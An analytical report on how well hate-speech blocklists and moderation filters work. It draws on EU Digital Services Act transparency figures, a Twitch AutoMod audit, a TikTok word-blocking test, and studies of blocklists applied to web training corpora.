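The simulation did not compare groups, and precision might have differed greatly between, say, comments about women and comments about Muslims. Its main purpose was to find out how much labelling it takes to measure recall. Estimating precision takes fairly little work, because moderators only have to re-read a sample of what the system removed. To estimate recall, they must also look for violations among everything it left up, where violations are rare. If one visible post in 1,000 breaks the rules, moderators must label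 about 96,000 random posts to estimate that share to within 20%. Wei and colleagues could cut the labelling by up to half by sorting comments into bands with a classifier and sampling each band separately.

Each further breakdown multiplies the number of labels needed. At one violation in 1,000, separate estimates for the EU's 24 official languages would need about 2.3 million labels by simple random sampling, and dividing the posts by the group they attack would require more. A company can fairly object to paying for that every six months, but it could still label posts about a few groups it has reason to worry about. Abuse is often much more common among such posts than one in 1,000. At 5.9%, the rate in Civil Comments, about 1,500 labels per estimate give the same relative precision.

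In a second study, of Reddit comments from December 2022, Wei and colleagues estimated that moderation had removed at most 10% of personal attacks in r/politics, but up to 84% in r/legaladvice. Both figures are upper limits, because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was a personal attack. r/legaladvice also removes many comments for being off topic, which inflates its figure. Even so, a single recall figure for all of Reddit would be a poor guide to how well members of r/politics are protected.

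### What EU law makes platforms disclose

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on how online services handle illegal and rule-breaking content. Since February 2024, it has required all but small companies to report on their moderation at least once a year. Article 15 requires the reports to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools.

The Act doesn't define accuracy, and Wei and colleagues warned that each company could choose whichever figure made it look best. They argued for interpreting accuracy as precision and recall. A wrong removal interferes with somebody's freedom of expression, so precision reflects how far a system respects that right. A miss may leave discriminatory content online, so they linked recall to the right not to suffer discrimination. This second link is weaker than it looks, because the average recall of 38.4% in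 the example of groups C and D doesn't show that one group gets less than half the protection of the other.

X gave neither measure in its older report. As an indicator of its possible error rate, it reported how many removals were appealed in each country and how many of those appeals succeeded. It also counted errors by automated tools and human moderators together.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced such free-form reports with templates. Companies must now give accuracy, precision and recall for content they remove automatically, and explain how they calculated the figures. Each type of moderation system has a separate row, so a keyword list that deletes posts on its own should have one too. Very large platforms, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and break the figures down by official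 EU language.

The numerical template has no rows for demographic groups. The instructions for the written part say companies should describe how error rates vary between "demographic categories or types of products", but only "where possible".

Language is a poor substitute for group membership. If groups A and B both write in German, the German row will show only their pooled precision of 11%. Turkish, Arabic and Romani are not official EU languages, so there is no row for many people in Europe who post in a minority language or suffer abuse in one. The rules also exclude image-only violations from the language figures.

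### What the first reports contain

Very large platforms published their first reports using the new templates in February 2026 and a second round that August, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first round, which covers the second half of 2025, for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU.

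The table shows the companies' own figures, collected by Trujillo and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the other figures, as explained below.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown | Implied share of violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages | at most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages | 3–11% |
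| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | none | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | countries | no possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | countries | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages | about 75% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | countries | about 1% |

Only four of the eight platforms gave figures by language, as the rules require, and X did so for just seven languages. (The study is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which one passage lists as reporting by country.) Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of posts, so it used countries as a stand-in, which combines Belgium's Dutch, French and German speakers into one figure. The study mentions no breakdown by demographic group for any platform.

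The headline figures are also hard to compare. Every error that lowers accuracy is either a missed violation or a wrong removal. If a company's three figures describe the same set of posts, they therefore reveal what share of that set broke the rules:

*share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]*

For YouTube, the implied share of violating posts is about 1.1%, which is believable for a broad sample. A system that removed nothing would therefore have been 98.9% accurate, the same as YouTube's. With a recall of 0.15%, YouTube's automated tools caught about three violations in every 2,000, if the company calculated recall in the usual way. Its recall for advertisements was 99.96%, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two figures are comparable.

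Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set of posts. A system with 94% precision and 95% recall must be at least about 89% accurate, whatever share of the posts are violations. Snapchat may have averaged the results of several systems.

TikTok's figures imply that about 96% of the posts in its test set broke the rules, which can't be true of TikTok as a whole. Social Media Today reported TikTok's statement that automated systems had dealt with 93.8% of all violating content without human review, which is exactly the recall in the table. This match suggests that TikTok's recall is automation's share of the violations the company found, which probably explains the 96%. Violations that nobody found would not count as misses, so if abusers attacked a small minority in terms that neither TikTok's software nor its moderators recognized, recall would stay at 93.8%.

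### Appeals as a measure of error

Evidence from appeals seems easier to gather, because companies already have the records. It can reveal a sudden change across a whole platform. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, for example, uses the number of appeals and their success rate to check whether a jump in Meta's removals reflected more wrongful blocking. But appeals work badly for comparing groups, because some people are much more likely than others to appeal.

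Suppose that in the first example 5% of the wrongly blocked messages from group A lead to a successful appeal, compared with 95% of those from group B. Each group then wins 190 appeals. If the platform defines precision as the share of removals not overturned on appeal, it will report 95% for group A and 62% for group B. The true figures are 5% and 60%, so the reported figures rank the two groups in the wrong order.

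The Digital Services Act allows this kind of reporting. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that a company may calculate "accuracy" from complaint outcomes and could then improve its score by granting fewer complaints. The paper suggests using successful appeals only as a minimum estimate of wrongful removals. If a company removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, provided the reversals were correct. That would show that the company had missed a target of no more than 3% wrongful removals, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. But the Act doesn't require companies to set a target in advance, so they usually don't have one.

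The records are large. Agarwal and colleagues cite a Commission review of the Act's first two years, when users contested about 165 million decisions and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Agarwal and colleagues also say that their method cannot test for discrimination and that it gives less protection to groups who appeal less. In the example, the method would show that at least 4.75% of the removals from group A were wrong, when the true share is 95%.

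Twitch, Discord and Reddit, which use word lists for much of their moderation, are not among the very large platforms in the Commission's list of reports, so they don't have to break down their error figures by language. The first yearly reports to cover a full calendar year on the new templates will be for 2026, and companies have until the end of February 2027 to publish them.

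## Controlled tests of a live system: the Twitch audit

Platforms report almost nothing about which groups their filters fail, but outsiders can investigate by sending messages of known content and recording what happens to each one. Shukla and colleagues did this on Twitch between December 2024 and January 2025. They sent about 300,000 messages, including about 107,000 in the main test.

### Posting hate speech that nobody reads

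Testing a hate speech filter means posting hate speech, which other people would see on most platforms. The researchers considered the 43 largest platforms for user-written content, plus Discord. They chose Twitch because a channel without tags is private in practice and because the streamer can see why AutoMod held a message. They preferred not to audit a platform that relied on a word list, since that would only show how complete the list was, but they came across Twitch's list by accident.

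The researchers ran three bots at a time. One posted messages, a second received the chat as a viewer would, and a third subscribed to Twitch's feed of messages in AutoMod's queue. The researchers used the term "pre-filtered" for messages that the first bot sent but neither of the other two received.

The messages came from four research collections, all in English and already labelled. In the table, a message counts as caught if it vanished or AutoMod held it. AutoMod's four discrimination filters were set to their maximum level.

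| Collection | Contents | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) | Social media posts, counted as hateful if every rater found them offensive | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Messages that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Statements about 13 minority groups, generated by the language model GPT-3 | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets from hate groups and their followers, plus harmless messages | 6% | 3% |
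| All four | | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, Twitch stopped harmless messages as often as hateful ones, so it did no better than blocking 41% of the messages at random. DynaHate is meant to be difficult, but the ToxiGen result is harder to excuse. The researchers sent only hateful ToxiGen statements that another classifier had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for toxicity, and Twitch let 93% through.

The 22% figure depends on how many messages came from each collection, and nobody knows how closely that mix resembles a Twitch chat, so it can't be used as an estimate of how much hate Twitch catches in ordinary use. The test also covered only the discrimination filters. A streamer who also switches on the filters for bullying and swearing would presumably catch more, and the researchers' screenshots show AutoMod holding anti-gay messages under those filters.

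Making the discrimination filters stricter barely helps. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, recall was 5.31% at AutoMod's lowest active setting and 6.42% at its highest. With AutoMod off, the site-wide check stopped about 11 tweets in 6,000, a recall of 0.18%.

### What the site-wide check stopped

The researchers sorted the hateful messages from SBIC, DynaHate and ToxiGen into the categories of AutoMod's four discrimination filters, then tested each category with only the matching filter turned on.

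| Category | Total recall | Share of caught messages that were pre-filtered | Recall from the site-wide check | Recall from AutoMod |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexuality and gender | 17.5% | 54.8% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 12.3% | 22.0% | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| Disability | 10.6% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 10.0% |
| Misogyny | 19.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 18.7% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. The pre-filtered figures only make sense as percentages of the messages Twitch caught, though Shukla and colleagues describe them as percentages of examples. In the sexuality and gender category, Twitch caught only 17.5% of hateful messages, so it can't have pre-filtered 54.8% of them.

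The site-wide check accounted for more than half of the blocking of homophobic and transphobic abuse, but almost none of the blocking of misogyny. The four categories rank in the same order in each of the three collections, so the ranking isn't a result of the mix of data. The figure for misogyny is probably low partly because many words used to abuse women are also everyday swear words, which Twitch could not ban from every channel without blocking a great deal of harmless chat.

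The ranking by total recall is much less reliable. Disability comes last largely because 78% of its messages came from ToxiGen, where Twitch caught hardly anything. Weighting the three collections equally would put disability first, at 23%, and race, ethnicity and religion last, at 15%.

### Black, Jewish and Muslim targets

The N-word, in its two forms, appeared nearly 800 times among the pre-filtered messages. The researchers therefore predicted that the site-wide check would do more to catch anti-Black hate than hate aimed at other groups. To test this, they switched off AutoMod's filter for race, ethnicity and religion, left the other three discrimination filters on, and looked at the results for SBIC and DynaHate. The site-wide check accounted for 37.4% of the recall on anti-Black hate, 6.1% on anti-Jewish hate and 8.6% on anti-Muslim hate.

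These percentages are easy to misread. Twitch did not catch 37.4% of the anti-Black messages. Of those it did catch, 37.4% had vanished before reaching AutoMod. If *w* is the recall from the site-wide check and *a* is the recall that AutoMod adds, then:

*share due to the site-wide check = w ÷ (w + a)*

so *w* is 0.60*a* for anti-Black hate, 0.065*a* for anti-Jewish hate and 0.094*a* for anti-Muslim hate. If AutoMod's three remaining filters were equally good at catching all three kinds of hate, the site-wide check caught about nine times as large a share of the anti-Black messages as of the anti-Jewish ones, and six times as large a share as of the anti-Muslim ones. Total recall would then be about one and a half times as high for anti-Black hate as for either of the others.

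But *a* may differ between the groups. If those three filters caught less anti-Black hate than anti-Jewish hate, AutoMod would account for some of the gap in the shares. The paper doesn't report recall by group for this run, so the gap in percentage points is unknown. Switching off the race filter also makes the site-wide check look more important than it is on a fully protected channel, because the race filter is the part of AutoMod most likely to catch racist messages.

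With all four filters on, Twitch caught a larger share of the hate against Black people, mentally disabled people and men than of the hate against other groups. The result for men is less surprising given that DynaHate's category for them consists of messages attacking gay, Black and Asian men, groups for which there are well-known slurs.

### Is there really a list, and is it biased?

Nobody outside Twitch has seen the site-wide list. The researchers inferred its existence from missing messages, but messages can go missing for other reasons. Twitch kept banning their bots, so the researchers had to create 30 accounts, and a message sent just before a ban might have disappeared regardless of its content.

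The audit's results make accidental loss a poor explanation. Only 0.18% of the hateful tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus disappeared when AutoMod was off, so accidental losses in that run were at most about two in a thousand. Accidents also wouldn't remove homophobic messages while leaving misogynistic ones. And messages about sexuality and gender kept disappearing after the researchers had switched off the filter for that category, which suggests a check that the streamer doesn't control.

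It is less certain that the check uses a literal list of words. A classifier that reacted only to the worst slurs would produce the same results, and Shukla and colleagues use "blocklist" for any explicit or implicit list of words that the check stops. Twitch's 2021 statement about its site-wide banned word filters makes an actual list more likely.

Bias in the list is harder to establish. Shukla and colleagues write only that the unequal performance is "perhaps due to bias in blocklist construction". The hateful messages about some groups may also contain more slurs. Even a list of every known slur would then protect those groups better, just as the list in the earlier example protected group C better than group D. The researchers raise the same difficulty elsewhere in the paper, suggesting that the check stopped more racist messages from SBIC than from ToxiGen because SBIC contains more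 of the listed slurs.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct, although the difference doesn't matter to someone reading the abuse, because recall is lower either way. Twitch could quickly add missing slurs to its list, but no list will catch abuse that contains no slurs.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by counting the messages about each group that contain a known slur and calculating what share of them vanished. The code and data from the audit are public, so this might not require sending any new messages. A cleaner test would be to insert slurs against each group, one at a time, into the same sentence and send each version with AutoMod off.

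One screenshot in the paper shows a message about hunting down trans people that reached the channel's own moderation tools instead of vanishing. The message uses the plural of a common slur for trans people, so the site-wide check seems to lack at least that form of the word, even though it catches far more in the sexuality and gender category than in any other.

### Changing only the slur

In another experiment, the researchers took 110 hateful SBIC messages that Twitch had let through and confirmed by hand that none contained a slur. They then used a program to replace the name of each group with a slur for that group. Twitch stopped all 110 altered messages. One was a joke about Black people being fast because the slow ones are in jail, which Twitch had let through when it said "black people" instead of the N-word.

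The rest of each message stayed the same, so the slur made the difference. This is much stronger evidence of reliance on slurs than the low recall on implicit hate, which might have had other causes. A broader check also supports this, since a language model found no swear words in 89.8% of the missed messages. AutoMod doesn't use the surrounding conversation. The researchers sent 100 hateful messages on their own, then sent them again mixed with 100 harmless ones, and Twitch blocked the same 35 both times.

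The altered messages included slurs against Jews and Muslims, so Twitch recognized at least some slurs against all three groups compared earlier. The researchers don't report how many of the 110 messages vanished and how many AutoMod held. If AutoMod held the messages with anti-Jewish slurs, the site-wide list lacks those slurs. Channels with AutoMod on would still be covered, but those with it off would show the slurs to everyone unless their own blocked terms or a moderator stopped them. Twitch reported that 95.9% of channels used AutoMod or human moderation in the first half of 2022, but this figure doesn't show how many relied on moderators alone.

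The experiment also suggests that the site-wide check adds little protection where AutoMod is fully on, because AutoMod would probably have held most messages containing the N-word anyway. On such a channel, the check may mainly cause Twitch to refuse messages outright that a moderator could otherwise have reviewed. Twitch caught far fewer sensitive words when their spellings were altered, though it still recognized almost every variant of the N-word.

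### Harmless uses

The researchers picked 20 sensitive words and phrases from SBIC, none of them slurs, to test whether AutoMod follows Twitch's policy of allowing empowering and affectionate uses. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write ten positive, educational or neutral sentences around each. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its maximum. It held the sentence "All LGBTQ people should live freely", and the listed reason was "Sexuality, sex, or gender".

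AutoMod blocked only 2% of the statements in the harmless half of ToxiGen, which are also about minority groups. These were easy cases, because the researchers had kept only statements that another classifier scored as very unlikely to be toxic. Still, the two results together suggest that AutoMod reacts to particular words, and that merely mentioning a minority usually does not trigger it. The 89.5% figure comes from sentences built around words that the researchers expected to cause problems, but such words come up often on a channel where gay people talk about their lives.

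Raising AutoMod from the middle setting to the maximum does not seem worthwhile. The change flagged 18 more of the 200 harmless sentences but caught only about 7 more hateful tweets out of 6,000 in the Implicit Hate Corpus.

This over-flagging comes from AutoMod, and a moderator can release anything that AutoMod holds. The site-wide check doesn't vary with AutoMod's settings, and no experiment measured its over-flagging. The researchers did not send reclaimed slurs in friendly messages, and they don't report how many harmless messages vanished.

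That gap matters because nobody on the channel can correct the site-wide check when it wrongly rejects a message. More than half of the sexuality and gender messages that Twitch caught had disappeared, so gay and trans users may have the most to lose if the list includes slurs they have reclaimed, though they may also benefit most from the list.

### Comparison with language models

Shukla and colleagues also tested seven open language models on 10,000 messages, half hateful and half harmless. The models had 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, and their instructions included Twitch's guidelines. A chart in the paper shows that they caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, while AutoMod caught 24%. Models available at the time could therefore detect most of what AutoMod missed from the text alone.

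The chart omits false positive rates, but it does give each system's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This is enough to work out each system's precision:

*precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1)*

The earlier formula then gives the false positive rate, with *v* equal to one half because half the sample is hateful. The models wrongly flagged roughly 19% to 37% of the harmless messages, compared with about 17% for AutoMod. The published scores are rounded, so these figures could be off by a few points. In a live chat where 99% of messages are harmless, even the model with the lowest rate would hold nearly a fifth of all messages if that rate stayed the same. The rate would probably be lower, because DynaHate's harmless messages are unusually hard to classify. But the comparison doesn't show that Twitch could have replaced AutoMod with one of these models without blocking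 harmless messages.

A language model may also flag a slur in a friendly sentence. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation service from Mistral treated slurs as harmful even in praise.

The researchers told Twitch about their findings before publishing them in July 2025. Twitch doesn't appear to have replied publicly or announced a change to the site-wide check. A repeat of the audit would still test a slightly different system, because Twitch has since finished introducing its prompts to reconsider.

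### Testing TikTok one word at a time

Posting suspected entries one by one is a more direct way to discover what is on a list. Journalists from the German public broadcasters NDR and WDR and the news programme Tagesschau did this on TikTok in 2022, after Tagesschau's team noticed that some users couldn't see its comments. They tested 100 words and phrases in comments posted from several accounts. According to Basic Thinking (2022), 19 of these failed to appear in at least three attempts from different accounts.

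The blocked words included "schwul" (gay), "homosexuell", "queer" and "LGBTQ", along with "Auschwitz", "Nationalsozialismus" (Nazism), "Porno" and "Sex". TAG24's *Is TikTok censoring LGBTQ+ phrases with hidden word filters?* reported that TikTok also suppressed comments that named common drugs, regardless of context. Senders had no reason to suspect anything, because they could post the comments but others could not see them, as DW's *TikTok censoring LGBTQ, Nazi terms in Germany* (2022) explains.

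Using different accounts was a sensible control, because TikTok might have been hiding everything from one suspicious account. The journalists also got an admission, which the Twitch researchers did not. TikTok confirmed that it automatically filtered potentially harmful comments, conceded that the procedure "was not targeted in this case", and promised to revise it. Table.Media's *TikTok filters content in Germany* (2022) reports that TikTok unblocked some of the words after the journalists confronted it.

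The test shows that TikTok blocked particular words, but the journalists chose which words to test, so 19 out of 100 doesn't estimate how much harmless speech TikTok hid. Catharina Felke, one of the reporters, told DW that the filter had disproportionately affected terms associated with LGBTQI people, which the blocked words make plausible. A stricter test would post otherwise identical comments with "homosexuell" and "heterosexuell" and check whether only one disappeared. TikTok may have been trying to stop abuse, since people use "schwul" as an insult, but a filter that hides every comment containing the word also hides replies from gay people who object.

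TikTok had made matching errors before. According to TheGayUK, after the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, tested hashtags on the platform, TikTok said it had fixed a fault that restricted some Arabic phrases because part of each might relate to pornography.

TikTok gave a similar explanation for blocking Peng Shuai, one of the names in the German test. Peng is a Chinese tennis player who had accused a senior Communist Party official of sexual assault, and TikTok has a Chinese owner, so the block looked like political censorship. The company told the journalists that its filter had matched the letters "hua", an Austrian insult for sex workers, inside "Shuai". If that was the whole explanation, comments containing "Joshua" or "chihuahua" should have disappeared too, which would have been easy to check by posting a few.

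## Running the lists over large text collections

The best measurements of actual blocklists come from people who build language models. They collect billions of web pages as training data and filter out text they consider harmful, sometimes with the Shutterstock list or the shortened Hatebase list. Both lists and much of the text are public, so a researcher can run a list over millions of pages and see exactly what it removes, which nobody outside Twitch can do with Twitch's list.

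A page dropped from training data stays on the web, and its author will probably never find out it was dropped. But the keyword matching works the same way as in a moderation filter.

### Tweets that contain a listed word

In an early measurement, Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from the full Hatebase list and found 33,458 people who had used at least one. They downloaded these people's past tweets, 85.4 million in all, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three paid raters judged each tweet. The raters were told to consider the context and not to call a tweet hateful merely because it contained an offensive word.

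A majority of the raters called only 5% of the tweets hate speech, and they unanimously called just 1.3% hate speech. They judged 76% offensive but not hateful, and about 17% neither. The released data has a slightly higher share of hate speech, 1,430 of 24,783 tweets (5.8%), according to *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech classifiers.

A list's precision depends on the rule it is used to enforce. On these tweets, a filter that used all of Hatebase would have had a precision of about 5% if the rule banned only hate speech, and above 80% if it banned all offensive language.

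The raters also made some of the same mistakes as a word list. When someone tweeted to ask why nobody was boycotting the "racist 'redskins'", the raters labelled the tweet hateful, probably because they skimmed it and noticed the slur.

The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on the tweets gives a rough idea of what a second check can add. Of the tweets it labelled hateful, 44% were hateful, a far higher precision than the list alone achieved, but it missed 39% of the hateful tweets. These figures may overstate its performance, since the researchers trained the final model on the same tweets they used to describe its errors.

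Every tweet in the sample contained a listed term, so the study can't show how much hate speech the list misses. The larger studies that followed have the same limitation, measuring what lists remove much better than what lists let through.

### What the Shutterstock list removed from C4

C4 comes from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Dodge and colleagues compared two versions of its English text, one with and one without the pages that the Shutterstock list filters out.

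| | Without the list | With the list | Removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pages | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Words and punctuation marks | 198 billion | 156 billion | 21% |

The average removed page had about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, more than three times as many as the average page that stayed. One match anywhere removes the whole page, so longer pages are more likely to be removed, whatever their subject.

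To find out what the removed pages were about, the researchers had a program sort 100,000 of them into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and baby care. The remaining 69% wasn't all harmless, since some groups consisted of hate speech and the researchers labelled whole groups, not individual pages. Still, a list that people adopt mainly to remove pornography evidently removed much else.

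Requiring more than one match would spare many of these pages. In *What's in the Box?* (2021), Luccioni and Viviano found at least one sexual term on 2.36% of pages in another sample of Common Crawl, at least three on 1.36% and at least ten on 0.73%. Among pages whose language resembled Wikipedia's, the figures were 1.81%, 0.42% and 0.08%. So about three-quarters of the Wikipedia-like pages with any sexual term had only one or two, as a page about contraception might.

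### Pages that mention gay people

Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 patterns that name a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. For each they calculated its *pointwise mutual information* with removal:

*PMI = log (share of pages mentioning the identity that the list removed ÷ share of all pages that it removed)*

A PMI of zero means the list removed pages mentioning the identity at the same rate as pages in general, and a positive value means it removed them at a higher rate. "Lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual" had the highest values, above any racial or ethnic term.

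Pages about any sexual orientation tend to contain the word "sex", which is on the list. This probably explains the group better than hostility to minorities does, since the group includes "heterosexual". Gay people still suffer most of the harm, because straight people can write about their marriages without naming their orientation. Page length may also contribute, since a long page is more likely to contain both an identity term and a listed word, and PMI doesn't correct for this.

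Some of the removed pages were pornography. The researchers read a random sample of 50 pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. If they read 50 pages for each word, the true shares could plausibly be from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay". The list correctly removed most of these pages if the goal was to exclude all sexual text, but it would have made many more errors on a site that allows sexual content between adults.

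### Pages in African American English

To study the effect on speakers of different varieties of English, the researchers used software that estimates which variety a text most resembles. The software was trained on 60 million tweets and US census data on the places they came from. The list removed 42% of the pages the software classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for white-aligned English and 7.2% for the rest.

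These are rates of removal, not false positive rates, because nobody checked how many of the removed pages in each dialect were harmless. They also depend on software designed for tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested how well that software works on web pages. With the same software and the same list, filtering cut the number of African American English documents by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. Three native speakers with training in linguistics then read a sample of the documents the software had picked.

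The readers found recognizable features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents. The share was 44.7% where the software estimated a probability between 50% and 60%, but only 23% where the estimate was above 90%. Many documents were lists of search terms or of musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne.

This leaves the removal rate for real African American English very uncertain. Let *g* be the share of the software's picks that really are in the dialect, *a* the removal rate for those, and *b* the removal rate for the misclassified remainder:

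*overall removal rate = g × a + (1 − g) × b*

Suppose that *g*, the share of documents classified correctly, is 40%. If the list removed misclassified documents at the 6.2% rate for white-aligned English, it must have removed about 84% of the correctly classified ones. If it removed half of the misclassified documents, which is possible if many were junk pages stuffed with search terms, it removed only about 18% of the correctly classified ones. Both estimates are well above 6.2%, but the gap would disappear if *b*, the removal rate for misclassified documents, were high enough.

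Grammar provides better evidence. Deas and colleagues used a second program that looks for 17 constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". A list of rappers' names would not contain these constructions. All 17 were less common after filtering. Leaving out "is" or "are" had been the most common and became much rarer, so the blocklist may affect some African American speakers more than others, depending on their region and class. This program was not designed for web text either, but its errors are unlikely to have all skewed the results in the same direction.

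Rap lyrics, which often contain listed words, account for only part of the loss. Almost 15% of the African American English documents overlapped substantially with known lyrics before filtering, and 12% did afterwards. If those shares apply to the document counts above, the list removed about half of the documents with lyrics and about 35% of the others.

The list had some of its intended effect. The readers judged a smaller share of the filtered documents to be stereotyped or inappropriate for a language model to imitate, though they hardly agreed about which ones. The list missed documents that contained "fuk" or swear words with asterisks in them.

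Replacing lists with trained models wouldn't necessarily help these speakers. Of 16 model-based filters that Deas and colleagues tested on web text, 13 were more likely to discard African American English than white mainstream English. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) found that a filter for image-caption pairs, which uses no word list, excluded material related to LGBTQ+ people at higher rates.

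### Sentences about women and men

Dialect is a rough guide to who wrote a text. Other studies look at whom a text is *about*, which is easier to establish but does not identify the author. A page containing the word "lesbian" may be a lesbian's diary, a church newsletter or an advertisement for pornography aimed at men.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on sentences that name real people. They took five samples from the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents and 128,000 mentions of people. They matched the names to Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

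The table shows the share of mentions that each filter would remove. The last three filters are classifiers.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Shortened Hatebase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| FastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
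| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men of the same origin. Two of the classifiers removed far fewer mentions overall, but the relative gap between women and men was wider. The classifier profanity-check removed mentions of Western women at about four times the rate for Western men. Switching from the list to this classifier would remove fewer sentences about women but could still widen the relative gap.

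(The other two filters in the study keep documents that resemble Wikipedia or pages popular on Reddit. They removed more mentions of men, but they are not designed to find harmful text and left most of it in.)

Part of the gap between women and men comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the lists and classifiers removed, but it isn't among the five most common for Western women in the data as a whole. Models were similarly overrepresented among post-colonial women. The database is heavily skewed towards men and Westerners and covers only people prominent enough to have an entry, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary women writing about their own lives.

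The five entries on the Shutterstock list that matched most often were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". In a collection of sentences about famous people, "dick" must often be a first name, as in Dick Cheney. If so, these errors raised the removal rates for men, and the list's other entries affected women even more disproportionately than the table shows.

For the shortened Hatebase list, the five were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". Davidson and colleagues had shortened the list to make it more precise, using tweets that their raters had judged. A list can lose that precision when it is applied to another kind of text. "Married to" may have been a useful warning sign in those tweets, but in biographies it introduces a person's spouse.

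### Sentences about transgender people

The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues also used Common Crawl. It covered four filters (the same two lists and two classifiers) and three guardrail models of about the same size: Llama Guard 3 from Meta, MD-Judge, and Qwen3Guard from Alibaba. The researchers searched for sentences that mention a gender, a transgender or cisgender (not transgender) person, or a nationality. The table shows how often five of the seven systems flagged these sentences.

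| System | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men | Central American |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock list | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% | 99.3% |
| Shortened Hatebase list | 3.5% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% | 98.7% |

The difference between the two lists is what one would expect from their contents. The Shutterstock list consists largely of sexual vocabulary, which often appears in text about trans people, from medical advice to pornography. The Hatebase list has no vocabulary relating to trans people, so few of its terms match such text.

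Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so 76.8% is not the share of all sentences about trans people that the Shutterstock list would remove. A list's rate rises when it flags more sentences, and also when the other filters flag fewer.

Suppose the Shutterstock list flags 20 of every 1,000 sentences about trans people and the same proportion about cisgender people. If the other filters flag another 6 about trans people and another 21 about cisgender people, the list accounts for 20 of the 26 flagged sentences about trans people (77%) and 20 of the 41 about cisgender people (49%). These percentages nearly match the published ones, even though the list in this example flags both groups' sentences at the same rate. The audit therefore doesn't establish whether the list flags sentences about trans people more often,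 or by how much. The earlier benchmark avoids this problem for women because it counted every mention, flagged or not.

The stated base is also inconsistent with the reported rates. If every sentence had at least one flag, the rates for the four filters would add up to at least 100%. They add up to 101% for transgender mentions but only 77% for cisgender mentions. Either at least 23% of the cisgender sentences had no flag, or the researchers counted flags differently than they describe. If the base does include unflagged sentences, they lower the cisgender rate and exaggerate the gap.

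### Why almost everything Central American was flagged

Stranisci and colleagues treat the Central American figures as evidence that filters erase a marginalized region, but they don't explain why the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of these sentences. A list with no Central American entries would be unlikely to flag that many sentences about news, travel and football.

Pornography or escort advertising is a more likely explanation. The United Nations classification the researchers used includes Mexico in Central America, and sexual websites often sort people by nationality. The other filters' results fit this explanation. The shortened Hatebase list flagged 0.2% of the sentences, and the two classifiers, which look for toxic or abusive language, flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. The pattern is similar for Eastern Asian mentions, of which the Shutterstock list flagged 82.2% and the Hatebase list flagged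 3%.

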